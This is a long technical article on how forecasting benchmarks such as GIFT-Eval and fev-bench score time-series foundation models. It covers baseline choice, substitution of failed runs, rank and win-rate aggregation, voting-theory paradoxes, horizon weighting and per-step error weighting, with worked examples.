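The published figures suggest that something similar happens on GIFT-Eval. Timestral-209M has a relative MASE of 0.6575 and a relative CRPS of 0.4460, which is 32% lower. If the model's and the baseline's distributions were equally good, the two numbers would be about the same. If the baseline had no spread, the model's distribution were perfect and the errors were normal, the relative CRPS would be 23% lower. A gap of 32% is hard to explain unless the baseline's distribution is often worse than a point forecast. The evidence isn't conclusive, because real errors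 aren't normal and the two measures weight the series in a task differently.

Aksu and colleagues took their baselines from the statsforecast library and don't describe how it set the intervals. To save time, they gave every statistical method only 1,000 values of history. For five-minute data that is three and a half days, which is too short to contain a weekly cycle.

A weak seasonal naive baseline can't change how models rank under a geometric mean, but a poorly implemented competing method can change the conclusion. Hyndman, summarising a 2024 review by Christoph Bergmeir, says the biggest problem Bergmeir identified in papers on foundation models is poorly implemented statistical methods. These papers often test classical methods without tuning them, or without the averaging of several methods that made them strong, and then claim that the foundation model is better. To judge whether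 foundation models beat classical forecasting, a reader needs to know how the evaluators ran AutoETS and AutoARIMA, because this can't be judged from the skill score against a naive forecast.

Skill scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable either. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict the effects of planned events, using a baseline that repeats the last observed value. Its best foundation models, t0-gamma, TimesFM-3 and TS-ICL, have skill scores of 61% to 65%, while the leader on fev-bench has about 50%. Part of this difference may come from the baseline, since repeating the last value ignores any daily cycle. Within one benchmark, it is simple to convert scores from one baseline to another. If the last-value forecast had a relative error of 1.5 against the seasonal naive, a model with a relative error of 0.66 would have 0.44 against the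 last-value forecast, and its skill would rise from 34% to 56%.

### Corrections to the baseline

When GIFT-Eval corrected its seasonal naive and last-value scores in July 2025, two models, AutoETS and a foundation model called Timer, each fell two places, to 35th and 36th, according to the update log in Aksu and colleagues' repository. N-BEATS rose one place to 27th.

By the proof above, changing the baseline should not change any model's position. But the leaderboard apparently ordered models by average rank at the time, and the two naive methods are also ranked in the table. If their corrected scores moved both above AutoETS and Timer, each of those models would fall exactly two places. This is a guess, since the reason isn't in the log. N-BEATS's rise could have come from small changes in the task-by-task rankings.

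The correction matters more for anyone who copies numbers from older papers. It changed the divisor of every relative score, so relative CRPS values from before and after July 2025 can't be compared directly. Since the change is the same factor for all models, the maintainers or anyone else with both sets of baseline scores can convert the old geometric means.

### Failed runs

On fev-bench, a model that crashes or times out gets a ratio of exactly 1, because the seasonal naive's error replaces its own. Aksu and colleagues did the same for statistical methods that needed more than a day on a dataset. A practical argument for this rule is that a company whose forecasting system fails overnight would probably fall back on something like yesterday's values.

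For a model with a typical relative error of 0.5, one failure on fev-bench raises the average by 0.7%. In the 2024 GIFT-Eval results, a failure on the long bizitobs_application task would have raised Moirai-Large's geometric mean by 2.3%. On the medium task, where the model's actual score was 1.83, a failure would have improved the mean by lowering it 0.6%.

AutoETS may have benefited in this way. On hourly electricity data at the medium horizon, its relative MAPE and relative CRPS are both exactly 1.00, which is what a timeout would produce. At the long horizon, where it evidently finished, it scored $1.38 \times 10^{25}$.

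Substitutions can also make up a large part of a method's record. AutoARIMA, an automatic version of another classical method, averages exactly 1.00 on both measures at the ten-second, five-minute and ten-minute sampling intervals. These cover 24 of the 97 tasks, and AutoARIMA most likely timed out on all of them. A reader would conclude from these averages that it is no better than the seasonal naive on high-frequency data, when it may never have produced a forecast. Benchmarks should publish the number of substituted scores beside each average, along with the model's average on the tasks it completed.

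## Averaging ranks and win rates across datasets

Ranking the models on each task limits the effect of a failure like AutoETS's on the electricity data, because a model can do no worse than last. With 21 models, one such failure can change a model's average rank over 97 tasks by at most 20/97, or about 0.2.

### From ranks to win rates and Elo scores

The first step in computing an average rank is to order the $M$ models on each task from lowest to highest error. Tied models each receive the average of the places they occupy.

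The win rate comes from the same orderings. A model with rank $r$ on a task has beaten $M-r$ of its $M-1$ competitors there. Averaging that share over all tasks gives

$$W = 1 - \frac{\bar{r}-1}{M-1},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the model's average rank. Shchur and colleagues show that the formula also holds with ties, provided a tie counts as half a win. The two numbers therefore always put the models in the same order. In the 2024 GIFT-Eval results, PatchTST had the best average rank, 5.72 of 21, which is a win rate of 76%. The win rate is easier to read, since an average rank of 5.72 would be excellent among 50 models and poor among seven.

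Chatbot leaderboards often report Elo scores, a scale that comes from chess. The usual calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor $j$ a strength $\theta_j$ and sets the probability that $j$ beats $k$ to

$$\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\theta_k)}}.$$

The evaluator chooses the strengths that make the observed wins most likely. With those strengths, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

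$$(M-1)\,W_j = \sum_{k\neq j} \sigma(\theta_j-\theta_k).$$

If A has a higher strength than B, the formula gives A a better chance than B of beating each of the other models, and a better than even chance of beating B. A's chances add up to more than B's, so its win rate is higher. Sorting by Elo score, win rate or average rank therefore gives the same order.

This proof requires every pair of models to be compared equally often, which is the case when every model runs on every task. Chatbot users vote on whichever pair the site shows them, so one model may have faced weaker opponents than another. Bradley-Terry, unlike a plain win rate, corrects for that difference, but a complete forecasting benchmark doesn't need the correction.

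### What ranks discard

Ranks don't depend on units. Errors in megawatts and errors relative to a baseline give the same order on a task, so the evaluator doesn't need a baseline at all. In exchange, ranks discard the size of each win. These are neighbouring results from GIFT-Eval's only quarterly task in 2024 (DeepAR is another neural network trained separately for each task):

| Model | Relative CRPS | Rank of 21 |
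|---|---|---|
| TFT | 0.837 | 7 |
| Chronos-Base | 0.840 | 8 |
| Chronos-Large | 0.840 | 9 |
| DeepAR | 0.841 | 10 |
| Chronos-Small | 0.846 | 11 |
| TimesFM | 0.853 | 12 |
| Moirai-Small | 0.932 | 13 |

TimesFM ranks five places below TFT with an error 2% higher, while Moirai-Small ranks one place below TimesFM with an error 9% higher.

The gap in rank between two models on a task is one plus the number of models that finish between them. Average rank therefore does measure distance in a way, but in numbers of competitors, so the result depends on which other models are included.

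### A third model can reverse the other two

Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks. Adding a third model, C, gives these ranks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, without C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, with C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, with C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

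Adding C, which has the worst average rank of the three, puts B ahead of A. A still beats B on three of the five tasks, and neither model's forecasts have changed. C comes last on the first three tasks and falls between B and A on the other two, so it widens the rank gap between A and B only on the tasks B wins. A's win rate stays at 60%, while B's rises from 40% to 70% because B beats C on every task.

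If each task is a voter and each model a candidate, averaging ranks is the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century. It violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this condition to benchmarks by requiring that the comparison of two models depend only on how each metric compares those two, not on where it ranks any others.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no method of combining rankings can always meet this condition while also respecting unanimous preferences and preventing any single voter from dictating the result. Deciding each pair of models by a majority of tasks satisfies independence, but it may not produce a ranking. If the models rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B on three tasks, then A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

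Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the rankings. A geometric mean of relative errors also uses the sizes of the errors, and it compares forecasters A and B using only their own errors, so adding forecaster C can't reverse the order of A and B.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov et al., 2022) proposes ranking machine-learning systems by voting rules instead of mean scores. The case for this is good when a benchmark mixes quantities with no common unit, such as accuracy and running time. It is weaker for forecasting errors, because dividing them by a baseline's error makes them at least roughly comparable.

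Reversals may be rare when there are many tasks. *Better than Average* (2021), which recommends Bradley-Terry for comparing language systems, searched its own data for groups of three systems in which the third reversed the order of the other two. It found none with more than 10 test instances. This is reassuring about clear leads, but less so about leaderboards where neighbouring models are a fraction of a rank apart and dozens of others could enter.

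A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, though the effect is small in Shchur and colleagues' tables. Leaving out one model, Moirai-2.0, raises CatBoost's win rate from 34.4% to 35.7% and the statistical ensemble's from 45.5% to 46.7%, but doesn't change the order of the models they list or the skill scores. Significance tests based on average ranks also depend on which models are included, which is why Benavoli, Corani and Mangili advise against them in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015).

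### Several sizes of one model

The 21 entries in GIFT-Eval's 2024 table include three sizes of Chronos and three of Moirai. Models from the same family often finish close together, so a competitor that falls just behind a family can lose three places instead of one. In the quarterly example, three of the four models between TFT and TimesFM are sizes of Chronos. If the evaluators had entered only the largest model of each family, TFT and TimesFM would have been three places apart instead of five.

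This could affect the order at the top of the table. PatchTST's lead over Moirai-Large was 0.27 of a rank, or about 26 places in total over the 97 tasks. Two extra models from the same family ranking between them on 13 tasks would be enough to create or erase a lead of that size. Smaller Moirai models can also worsen Moirai-Large's average rank by beating it.

Counting first places has the opposite problem, known in elections as vote splitting. In the count by Aksu and colleagues, Crossformer came first on 16 tasks and Moirai-Large on 12, but the three sizes of Moirai together came first on 25. If Moirai-Large had been the only Moirai model entered, it would also have come first on any of the remaining 13 tasks where only the other Moirai models beat it.

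Voting theory also has a condition, independence of clones, that adding redundant candidates shouldn't change the ranking. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Elo ratings are vulnerable to redundancy, and that voting theory doesn't protect against redundant voters because every vote in an election is supposed to count. GIFT-Eval has redundant voters in this sense because it uses some datasets at three horizons. The repeated datasets affect geometric means as much as ranks.

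*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated adding copies of a model to chatbot leaderboards. On some leaderboards, including one for coding, this raised some models by around eight places on average. The models that gained had scores close to those of many others, while the very best and very worst gained little. The result only partly carries over to forecasting, because an exact copy of a forecasting model makes the same errors as the original on every task, whereas a copy on a chatbot leaderboard receives its own votes and may rank higher by chance. Submitting slightly different versions of a forecasting model does give several chances at a good result.

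fev-bench creates copies in another way. If a model's developers report that its training data overlapped with a task, the benchmark replaces its result there with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model. This affects 28 of the 100 tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10 for TimesFM-2.5, and eight each for FlowState and Toto-1.0. On at least six tasks, four or more entries therefore have the same score, and a model that narrowly beats Chronos-Bolt gets a win over each of them. Shchur and colleagues checked whether this mattered by dropping the 10 tasks with reported overlap, after leaving out Moirai-2.0, and the order stayed the same.

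The simplest way to handle model families is to include one model from each, chosen before anyone sees the results. An evaluator who wants to show every model size can instead give each family a total weight of one when computing win rates.

### Frequent wins and large wins on fev-bench

Win rates and skill scores also disagree when nobody has added or removed a model. These are some of the fev-bench results under SQL, the benchmark's probabilistic measure:

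| Model | Win rate | Average rank of 21 | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 6.3 | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 6.5 | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 7.1 | 41.5% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 11.9 | 20.7% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 14.1 | 23.0% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | 14.4 | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 17.1 | 0.0% |

The first three models finish in opposite orders on the two measures. TabPFN-TS, which applies a foundation model for tables to time series, wins less often than FlowState but has a 2.7% lower geometric mean error. Its lower error probably comes from using covariates, such as prices or weather forecasts, which FlowState ignores. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, TabPFN-TS's skill falls from 42.5% to 34.1% if it doesn't receive them. That loss alone would lower its skill on the whole benchmark to about 38%, below FlowState's.

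A retailer who already knows next month's prices and promotions therefore has good reason to try TabPFN-TS. Someone who has only the past values of a series would do better to start with FlowState, which also takes only 2.3 seconds per 100 series, compared with 109 for TabPFN-TS. This disagreement remains when Shchur and colleagues give every domain or every group of frequencies equal weight, and when they drop the tasks with reported overlap.

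The second disagreement is more fragile. The statistical ensemble, which combines several classical methods, has a much higher win rate than CatBoost but a lower skill score, so it must lose heavily on some tasks. One likely reason is that the evaluators gave it only the last 1,000 values of each series and capped its season length at 200 steps. Five-minute data has 288 steps in a day, so the ensemble couldn't model its daily cycle.

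The ensemble also ran out of time on four tasks, which count as ties with the seasonal naive. Even if it had done as well on those four as on the other 96, its skill would have been about 21.5%, still below CatBoost's 23.0%.

Giving every frequency group equal weight makes monthly, quarterly and yearly data count for more. The ensemble then leads CatBoost on both measures, with a win rate of 52.7% to 31.8% and a skill score of 23.2% to 20.5%. It also leads on both when every domain has equal weight. For a company with monthly sales figures, the ensemble is probably the better starting point, regardless of the headline skill scores.

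CatBoost's weak quantiles also hold down its win rate. On MASE, it is ahead of the ensemble on both measures.

AutoETS beats other models more often than the seasonal naive model does, but its geometric mean error is 27% higher than the seasonal naive model's. A company that runs thousands of forecasts without anyone looking at them shouldn't use AutoETS unless a check catches its failures.

### When to use ranks, skill scores or both

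In the 2024 GIFT-Eval results, PatchTST came first on MAPE, CRPS and Rank. Rank is based on CRPS, so these aren't three separate confirmations. Any flaw in CRPS carries over to Rank, and a model with only point forecasts does badly on both. If a model has a good average CRPS, a good rank adds only evidence that the average isn't due to a few extreme tasks. Ranks based on MASE, which the leaderboard now also shows, are a somewhat more independent check.

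Ranks are most useful when the sizes of the errors are unreliable or can't be compared across tasks. A tiny actual value, a bug in one model's code or a baseline that fails can all produce an enormous ratio that has little to do with forecasting ability. The evaluator may also not know how much an error matters on each task. In these cases, counting wins is a reasonable way to keep a few numbers from having too much influence.

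Skill scores are better than win rates when larger errors do more harm, as they usually do for someone who acts on the forecasts. They also don't change when models are added to a leaderboard. Chronos-2 has a win rate of 91.4% against the 20 other models in Shchur and colleagues' table. If five new models each beat it on 60% of tasks, its win rate would fall to 81%, while its skill score would stay at 47.3%. Win rates from tables with different models therefore can't be compared, even when the tasks are identical.

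A public benchmark should report both skill and win rate, because its users have different needs and can look at individual tasks when the two measures disagree. Ashok and colleagues report both for WhatIf-Bench, with skill as the main measure. On quantile loss, the language model Claude-Opus-4.8, at its high reasoning setting, has the highest skill, 72.5% compared with 64.5% for t0-gamma. But t0-gamma has the highest win rate, 66.2% compared with 63.2% for Claude-Opus-4.8.

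The evaluators asked the language models only for medians, which hurts their scores on quantile loss. On WAPE, which scores only the median, Claude leads on both measures. Without quantiles, Claude probably lost many close contests on quantile loss but still won those where it had a large lead. A user who needs quantiles has reason to prefer t0-gamma, which is also thousands of times faster.

If the order of two models differs between the two measures, the evaluator can also report the share of tasks on which one beats the other. This pairwise win rate doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison. A list of the tasks with the largest ratios between the two models' errors shows which tasks contribute most to the difference in skill.

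Ansari and colleagues also report "improvability", the average gap between a model and whichever model did best on each task. On fev-bench under SQL, it is 3.6% for Chronos-2 and 10.4% for the next best model. This is useful to someone who has to use one model for every task and wants to know how much accuracy they lose by doing so. Like a win rate, improvability depends on the pool of models, since a new model that does very well on one task widens the gap for all the others.

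## Comparing results for short, medium and long horizons

PatchTST came first on MAPE, CRPS and average rank in the 2024 GIFT-Eval results, but it owes those wins to the longer forecasts. Aksu and colleagues also report the results separately for short, medium and long horizons:

| Tasks | Lowest MAPE | Lowest CRPS | Best average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Chronos-Base, 0.750 | Chronos-Large, 0.586 | Moirai-Large, 5.40 |
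| Medium | PatchTST, 0.903 | PatchTST, 0.519 | PatchTST, 4.00 |
| Long | Moirai-Small, 0.919 | PatchTST, 0.437 | PatchTST, 4.43 |
| All 97 | PatchTST, 0.860 | PatchTST, 0.563 | PatchTST, 5.72 |

PatchTST is fifth on all three measures on the short tasks, which make up more than half of the benchmark. Someone who needs short forecasts and looks only at the bottom row would pick PatchTST, although four other models do better on those tasks.

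### How the weighting decides the winner

The published average ranks are consistent with 55 short, 21 medium and 21 long tasks. For PatchTST,

$$\frac{55 \times 6.87 + 21 \times 4.00 + 21 \times 4.43}{97} = 5.72,$$

and the same weights reproduce Moirai-Large's 5.99. The per-task tables confirm the counts. Of GIFT-Eval's 55 datasets, counted separately by sampling frequency, 21 appear at all three horizons and 34 only at the short one.

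Other weightings of the same ranks are just as easy to defend:

| Weighting | PatchTST | Moirai-Large | iTransformer | Chronos-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equal (published) | 5.72 | 5.99 | 6.37 | 8.32 |
| Every horizon group equal | 5.10 | 6.31 | 5.77 | 9.48 |
| Every dataset equal | 6.32 | 5.65 | 7.22 | 7.68 |
| Short tasks only | 6.87 | 5.40 | 7.49 | 6.16 |

The third row averages the three ranks of each repeated dataset before combining the datasets, so each of the 55 counts once. Moirai-Large then leads PatchTST by about two thirds of a rank. PatchTST's overall win on this measure therefore depends on counting 21 datasets three times. On relative CRPS, the same reweighting leaves the two almost tied at about 0.58.

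Giving the three groups equal weight has the opposite effect. Moirai-Large drops to fourth, behind TFT and iTransformer, another neural network that the evaluators trained separately for each task. When medium and long tasks have equal weight, Moirai-Large comes first only if the short tasks carry more than about 63% of the total weight. They carry 57% in the published average.

For a general claim about which model is better, equal weight per dataset seems the most sensible of these, because forecasting a dataset at three horizons doesn't make it three times as important. But the extra horizons test something new, so counting each dataset once probably gives them too little weight. A user interested in a particular horizon can avoid the problem by averaging only the tasks that resemble their own.

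### What "long" means

A long horizon on GIFT-Eval is a large number of steps and not necessarily a long time. For datasets without an established horizon, Aksu and colleagues chose a short one based on frequency and domain, then multiplied it by 10 for medium and by 15 for long. Most of the 21 repeated datasets have horizons of 48, 480 and 720 steps, and the two with ten-second readings have 60, 600 and 900. The time these cover depends on the sampling interval:

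| Interval | Repeated datasets | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 4 hours | 40 hours | 2.5 days |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 5 days |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 12 hours | 5 days | 7.5 days |
| 1 hour | 9 | 2 days | 20 days | 30 days |

Datasets with daily or less frequent values have only short tasks. Most daily tasks have a 30-day horizon, the same as the longest hourly forecast, and the yearly task has a six-year horizon. A "short" forecast can reach thousands of times further ahead than a "long" one.

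The groups also contain different kinds of data. All 15 tasks in economics and finance, healthcare, and sales have short horizons. The medium and long groups contain only tasks from energy, nature, transport, and web and cloud operations. Chronos-Large does well on healthcare data, but this doesn't improve its results in the long group, which has no healthcare data.

Aksu and colleagues found that series in the short group have stronger trends and more persistence, and they suggest that weaker trends make the longer forecasts harder. But trend and persistence are properties of the series rather than of the forecast length. Much of the difference probably comes from the monthly, quarterly and yearly series, which have strong trends and appear only in the short group.

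### A change of mix can look like an effect of horizon

An invented model shows how misleading a comparison between the groups can be. Its relative errors are worse at the long horizon on both kinds of data:

| | Hourly datasets | Monthly datasets | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 0.40 (2 tasks) | 0.90 (8 tasks) | 0.80 |
| Long horizon | 0.50 (8 tasks) | 0.95 (2 tasks) | 0.59 |

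The group average nevertheless improves from 0.80 to 0.59, because most of the long tasks use the hourly data, on which the model does well. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. GIFT-Eval is an extreme case, since its long group contains no monthly data.

The paradox affects comparisons between horizons, but it can't reverse the order of two models that ran the same tasks. If A has a lower average error than B in every group, A also has a lower overall average, whatever the weights, because the weights are the same for both. PatchTST and Moirai-Large can swap ranks only because each leads in some groups. The order can reverse if a developer leaves out some tasks, such as long ones on which the model ran out of memory.

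### The same datasets at all three horizons

Restricting the short group to the 21 repeated datasets removes the change of mix. These averages come from the per-task tables:

| Model | Average rank: short, medium, long | Average relative CRPS: short, medium, long |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 6.4, 4.0, 4.4 | 0.66, 0.52, 0.44 |
| Moirai-Base | 6.9, 6.4, 5.4 | 0.67, 0.64, 0.50 |
| Moirai-Large | 5.8, 6.8, 6.8 | 0.65, 0.63, 0.54 |
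| Chronos-Large | 5.5, 10.9, 11.0 | 0.63, 0.75, 0.62 |
| TimesFM | 8.7, 10.8, 11.3 | 0.73, 0.81, 0.65 |

Some of the published pattern remains. PatchTST still gains on its competitors as the horizon grows, and Chronos-Large still drops sharply. Moirai-Large still ranks ahead of PatchTST on the short tasks, but its lead shrinks from 1.5 ranks to 0.6.

TimesFM's published average rank worsens from 6.6 on the short tasks to 11.3 on the long ones, a drop of 4.7 places. When short and long tasks are compared on the same datasets, the drop is 2.6 places, so the change in datasets accounts for nearly half of the published decline. TimesFM did well on the 34 datasets that have only short tasks, with an average rank of 5.4.

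Its relative CRPS shows a small Simpson's paradox. The published group averages rise slightly, from 0.645 on the short tasks to 0.654 on the long ones, but when the comparison is limited to the same datasets, the average falls from 0.73 to 0.65.

### Why relative CRPS falls at long horizons

PatchTST's relative CRPS falls from 0.63 on all short tasks to 0.44 on the long ones, although values further ahead are usually harder to predict. The mix of datasets can't explain the fall, which is larger on the 21 repeated datasets, from 0.66 to 0.44. Relative CRPS is lower at the long horizon on 17 of them, and the median falls from 0.67 to 0.48, so the fall doesn't come from a few extreme tasks such as bizitobs_application, where the baseline failed at the long horizon.

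A relative error can fall because the model improves or because the baseline gets worse. The second explanation is more likely here, and the baseline's predictive distribution is probably the main cause. Under the usual formula, this distribution widens with the lead time even for a series that only fluctuates around a fixed daily pattern.

Suppose such a series has hourly values, normal errors and a correct standard deviation of $\sigma$ for the baseline. With the growing spread, the baseline's expected CRPS is 0.57σ over a two-day forecast and 0.99σ over a 30-day one. If a model's CRPS were 0.34σ at both horizons, its relative CRPS would fall from 0.59 to 0.34 even though its forecasts were no better.

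If this is what happens on GIFT-Eval, the fall should be largest where the long forecast covers the most seasons. PatchTST's results fit that prediction for the three sampling intervals with at least four datasets each:

| Interval | Days covered by a long forecast | Relative CRPS, short | Relative CRPS, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

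MAPE supports the same conclusion. It scores only the median forecasts, so the baseline's spread doesn't affect it. On the 21 datasets, PatchTST's relative MAPE rises from 0.77 on the short tasks to 0.90 on the medium and 0.96 on the long ones. By this measure, PatchTST's advantage over the seasonal naive nearly disappears at the long horizon, whereas it grows by CRPS. MAPE is erratic on data with values near zero, including solar power at night, so the exact values mean little here. But the shrinking advantage is still hard to explain if PatchTST's forecasts really became better relative to the baseline's.

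A relative CRPS of 0.44 on long tasks is therefore no evidence that PatchTST forecasts a month ahead better than two days ahead. Nor is it evidence that the raw errors shrank, because the published tables contain only ratios. An evaluator can still compare two models on the same long tasks, since they share the baseline. To compare one model across horizons, an evaluator needs its errors before they are divided by the baseline's, or at least a baseline whose spread suits the data.

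### Did step-by-step generation hurt Chronos and TimesFM?

Aksu and colleagues attribute the decline of Chronos and TimesFM to the way these models generate long forecasts. Both use their own predictions as input for later ones, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the forecast.

TimesFM and Chronos feed their predictions back in to very different degrees. TimesFM can output 128 steps at once, so it needs one pass for a 48-step forecast and six for a 720-step forecast. Chronos generates one value at a time, so a 720-step forecast needs 720 passes. If feeding predictions back in causes the drop in rank at longer horizons, Chronos should drop further than TimesFM. On the same datasets, Chronos-Large does drop further, losing 5.5 places between the short and long tasks compared with 2.6 for TimesFM.

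The results for Moirai provide some further support, since it predicts the whole horizon at once and its ranks change much less. Moirai-Large loses one place and Moirai-Base gains one and a half.

DeepAR doesn't fit this explanation well. It also generates its forecasts one step at a time, yet its average rank on the 21 datasets is about 13 at the short horizon, 10.5 at the medium and 12.7 at the long. It was weak at all three horizons, but it doesn't show the same decline. One difference is that the evaluators trained DeepAR separately for every task, while Chronos had to forecast 720 steps without training on the dataset.

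PatchTST had the same advantage, with 15 rounds of tuning for each dataset and horizon. Part of its growing lead over Chronos may come from this tuning rather than from how either model generates forecasts.

The amount of history matters too. The evaluators gave TimesFM at most 512 past values, the maximum used in its training. For 15-minute data that is just over five days, so the model had to predict a week or more from less than a week of history. For Moirai, they searched over histories of 1,000 to 8,000 values. A model with too little history would do poorly at long horizons even if it produced all the values in one pass.

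Forecasts that take repeated passes can still rank well on individual datasets. TimesFM ranks second of 21 on hourly electricity use at 480 steps, which takes it four passes. On 15-minute electricity data, Chronos-Large falls from first place at the short horizon to fifth at both longer ones, a much smaller drop than its average.

Step-by-step generation probably contributed to Chronos's decline. The evidence that it contributed to TimesFM's is weaker, given that model's short history and the change in the mix of datasets. A proper test would compare two versions of one model, trained on the same data with the same amount of history, where one predicts the whole horizon at once and the other continues from its own predictions. The 2024 comparison changes the model, training data, amount of history and generation method together.

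### What newer models change

Developers have since reduced the number of times a model has to continue from its own output, and *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches. Toto-2 predicts multiple patches, or blocks of consecutive steps, from the same history before it has to continue from its own predictions. TimesFM-3 predicts overlapping blocks and blends the overlaps. Toto-2, TimesFM-3 and the t0 models also train on series with whole runs of patches left blank, which gives them practice at filling in long stretches.

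These changes should help if Aksu and colleagues' explanation is right, but we can't tell from the headline scores whether they did. Meyer and colleagues report that t0-beta has a relative CRPS of 0.4738 and a relative MASE of 0.6865 on GIFT-Eval, averaged over all tasks. Timestral-209M, which led the comparison of October 2026, has a relative CRPS of 0.4460. An average of 0.4460 would result from scores of 0.50 on the short tasks and 0.38 on the medium and long tasks, or from 0.40 and 0.51. A model with the first pair of scores would be a good choice for longer forecasts, and a model with the second pair would be a good choice for short ones.

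A drop from PatchTST's 0.56 in 2024 to 0.45 in 2026 doesn't show whether pretrained models have caught up at long horizons either, because the leaderboard changed how it averages scores and corrected its baseline in between. To find out, an evaluator would have to group the 97 task scores of a current model and of a freshly tuned PatchTST by horizon, using the same baseline for both.

Such a comparison also has to exclude models that saw the test data during training. Aksu and colleagues compared their clean version of Moirai with the original, whose training data overlapped with part of the benchmark. They found that the overlap usually helped, and that it tended to help more at longer horizons. These are Moirai-Large's relative CRPS scores on five-minute traffic data from Seattle:

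| Horizon | Without overlap | With overlap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.65 | 0.51 | 22% |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.31 | 52% |
| Long | 0.59 | 0.36 | 39% |

If a pretrained model has partly memorized the series, this may help it more two days ahead than four hours ahead, because recent values are already a good guide to the next four hours. An unusually strong long-horizon result from such a model is therefore a reason to check its training data.

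### One horizon per dataset

fev-bench uses one horizon per dataset to avoid correlated tasks. Shchur and colleagues preferred to spend the benchmark's 100 tasks on a wider range of data. The few datasets that appear more than once differ in the variables to predict or in the covariates. They acknowledge that repeating a dataset is useful for studying how a model responds to the horizon.

The main drawback of fev-bench's design is that tasks with longer horizons also use different data, so no selection of tasks can separate the effect of horizon from the effect of data. For an overall ranking, fev-bench is better than GIFT-Eval because no dataset counts three times for having three horizons. GIFT-Eval's 21 datasets that repeat across horizons are more useful for studying the effect of horizon, provided the evaluator leaves out the other 34.

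Even those 21 mix forecasts of a few hours with forecasts of a month. A grid operator with hourly data could narrow them down to the nine hourly datasets, where all the horizons mean the same thing in days:

| Model | Average rank, 2 days | Average rank, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Base | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Moirai-Base | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| PatchTST | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Moirai-Large | 7.1 | 6.6 |

Among these 2024 models, Chronos-Base would have been the natural first choice for planning two days ahead, though it ranks only eighth overall. For a month ahead, Moirai-Base and PatchTST are nearly tied, but an operator might well choose Moirai-Base because it needs no training on the operator's own data.

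## Scoring each step ahead separately

Even a single task mixes easy and hard predictions. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench average over all steps with equal weight, so when errors grow with lead time, a task's score mostly reflects the later steps.

### A 24-hour example

Suppose model A forecasts a city's electricity demand at midnight for the next 24 hours, and its average error $h$ hours ahead is $5\sqrt{h}$ MW. Errors grow this way for a series that drifts by independent changes of the same size. A's error is 5 MW for the first hour and 24.5 MW for the last, and it averages 16.80 MW over all 24. The last 12 hours contribute 64% of the total error, the first four contribute 8%, and the first contributes 1%.

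Model B halves A's error on the first four steps and is 5% worse on the other twenty. Its average is 16.93 MW, so a benchmark would report it as 0.8% worse. B saves about 15 MW in total over the first four hours and loses about 19 MW over the rest. If $E_A(h)$ and $E_B(h)$ are the two models' errors at lead time $h$, then

$$\frac{\sum_h E_B(h)}{\sum_h E_A(h)} = \sum_h w_h\,\frac{E_B(h)}{E_A(h)}, \qquad w_h = \frac{E_A(h)}{\sum_k E_A(k)}.$$

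The comparison is therefore a weighted average of the ratios at each step, in which step 24 counts 4.9 times as much as step 1. With squared error, step 24 would count 24 times as much, and B would be 7.4% worse. MASE doesn't even out the weights, because it divides every step of a series by the same number.

### Curves, ratios and weights

The simplest remedy is to plot each model's error against lead time. An evaluator who needs a single number can instead scale the errors at each lead time before averaging, or weight the lead times by how much they matter to the decision.

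To see how these differ, add a model C whose error is 10% lower than A's from 4 to 8 p.m. (lead times 17 to 20) and 3% higher at all other hours:

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all 24 hours (MW) | **16.80** | 16.93 | 16.84 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios to A | 1.000 | **0.928** | 1.007 |
| Average error, 4 to 8 p.m. (MW) | 21.5 | 22.6 | **19.3** |

Each summary has a different winner because the forecaster with the lowest error changes with lead time. The curves show that B has the lowest error up to lead time 4, C from 17 to 20, and A at all other lead times.

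The geometric mean weights the ratio at every step equally, and as with averages over tasks, the choice of baseline can't change the forecasters' ranking. An arithmetic mean of ratios may not solve the problem. Over a one-day horizon, the seasonal naive forecast for each hour is the value from the same hour of the previous day, so its error may be about the same at every step. If that error is 20 MW throughout, the arithmetic means are 0.840 for A and 0.847 for B, which are the plain average errors divided by 20 MW.

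Users don't always want to weight every ratio equally either. B's largest improvement at any of the first four hours is 5 MW, which may be worth very little to the operator. If the operator's main cost is reserve capacity for the evening peak, the relevant row of the table is the third.

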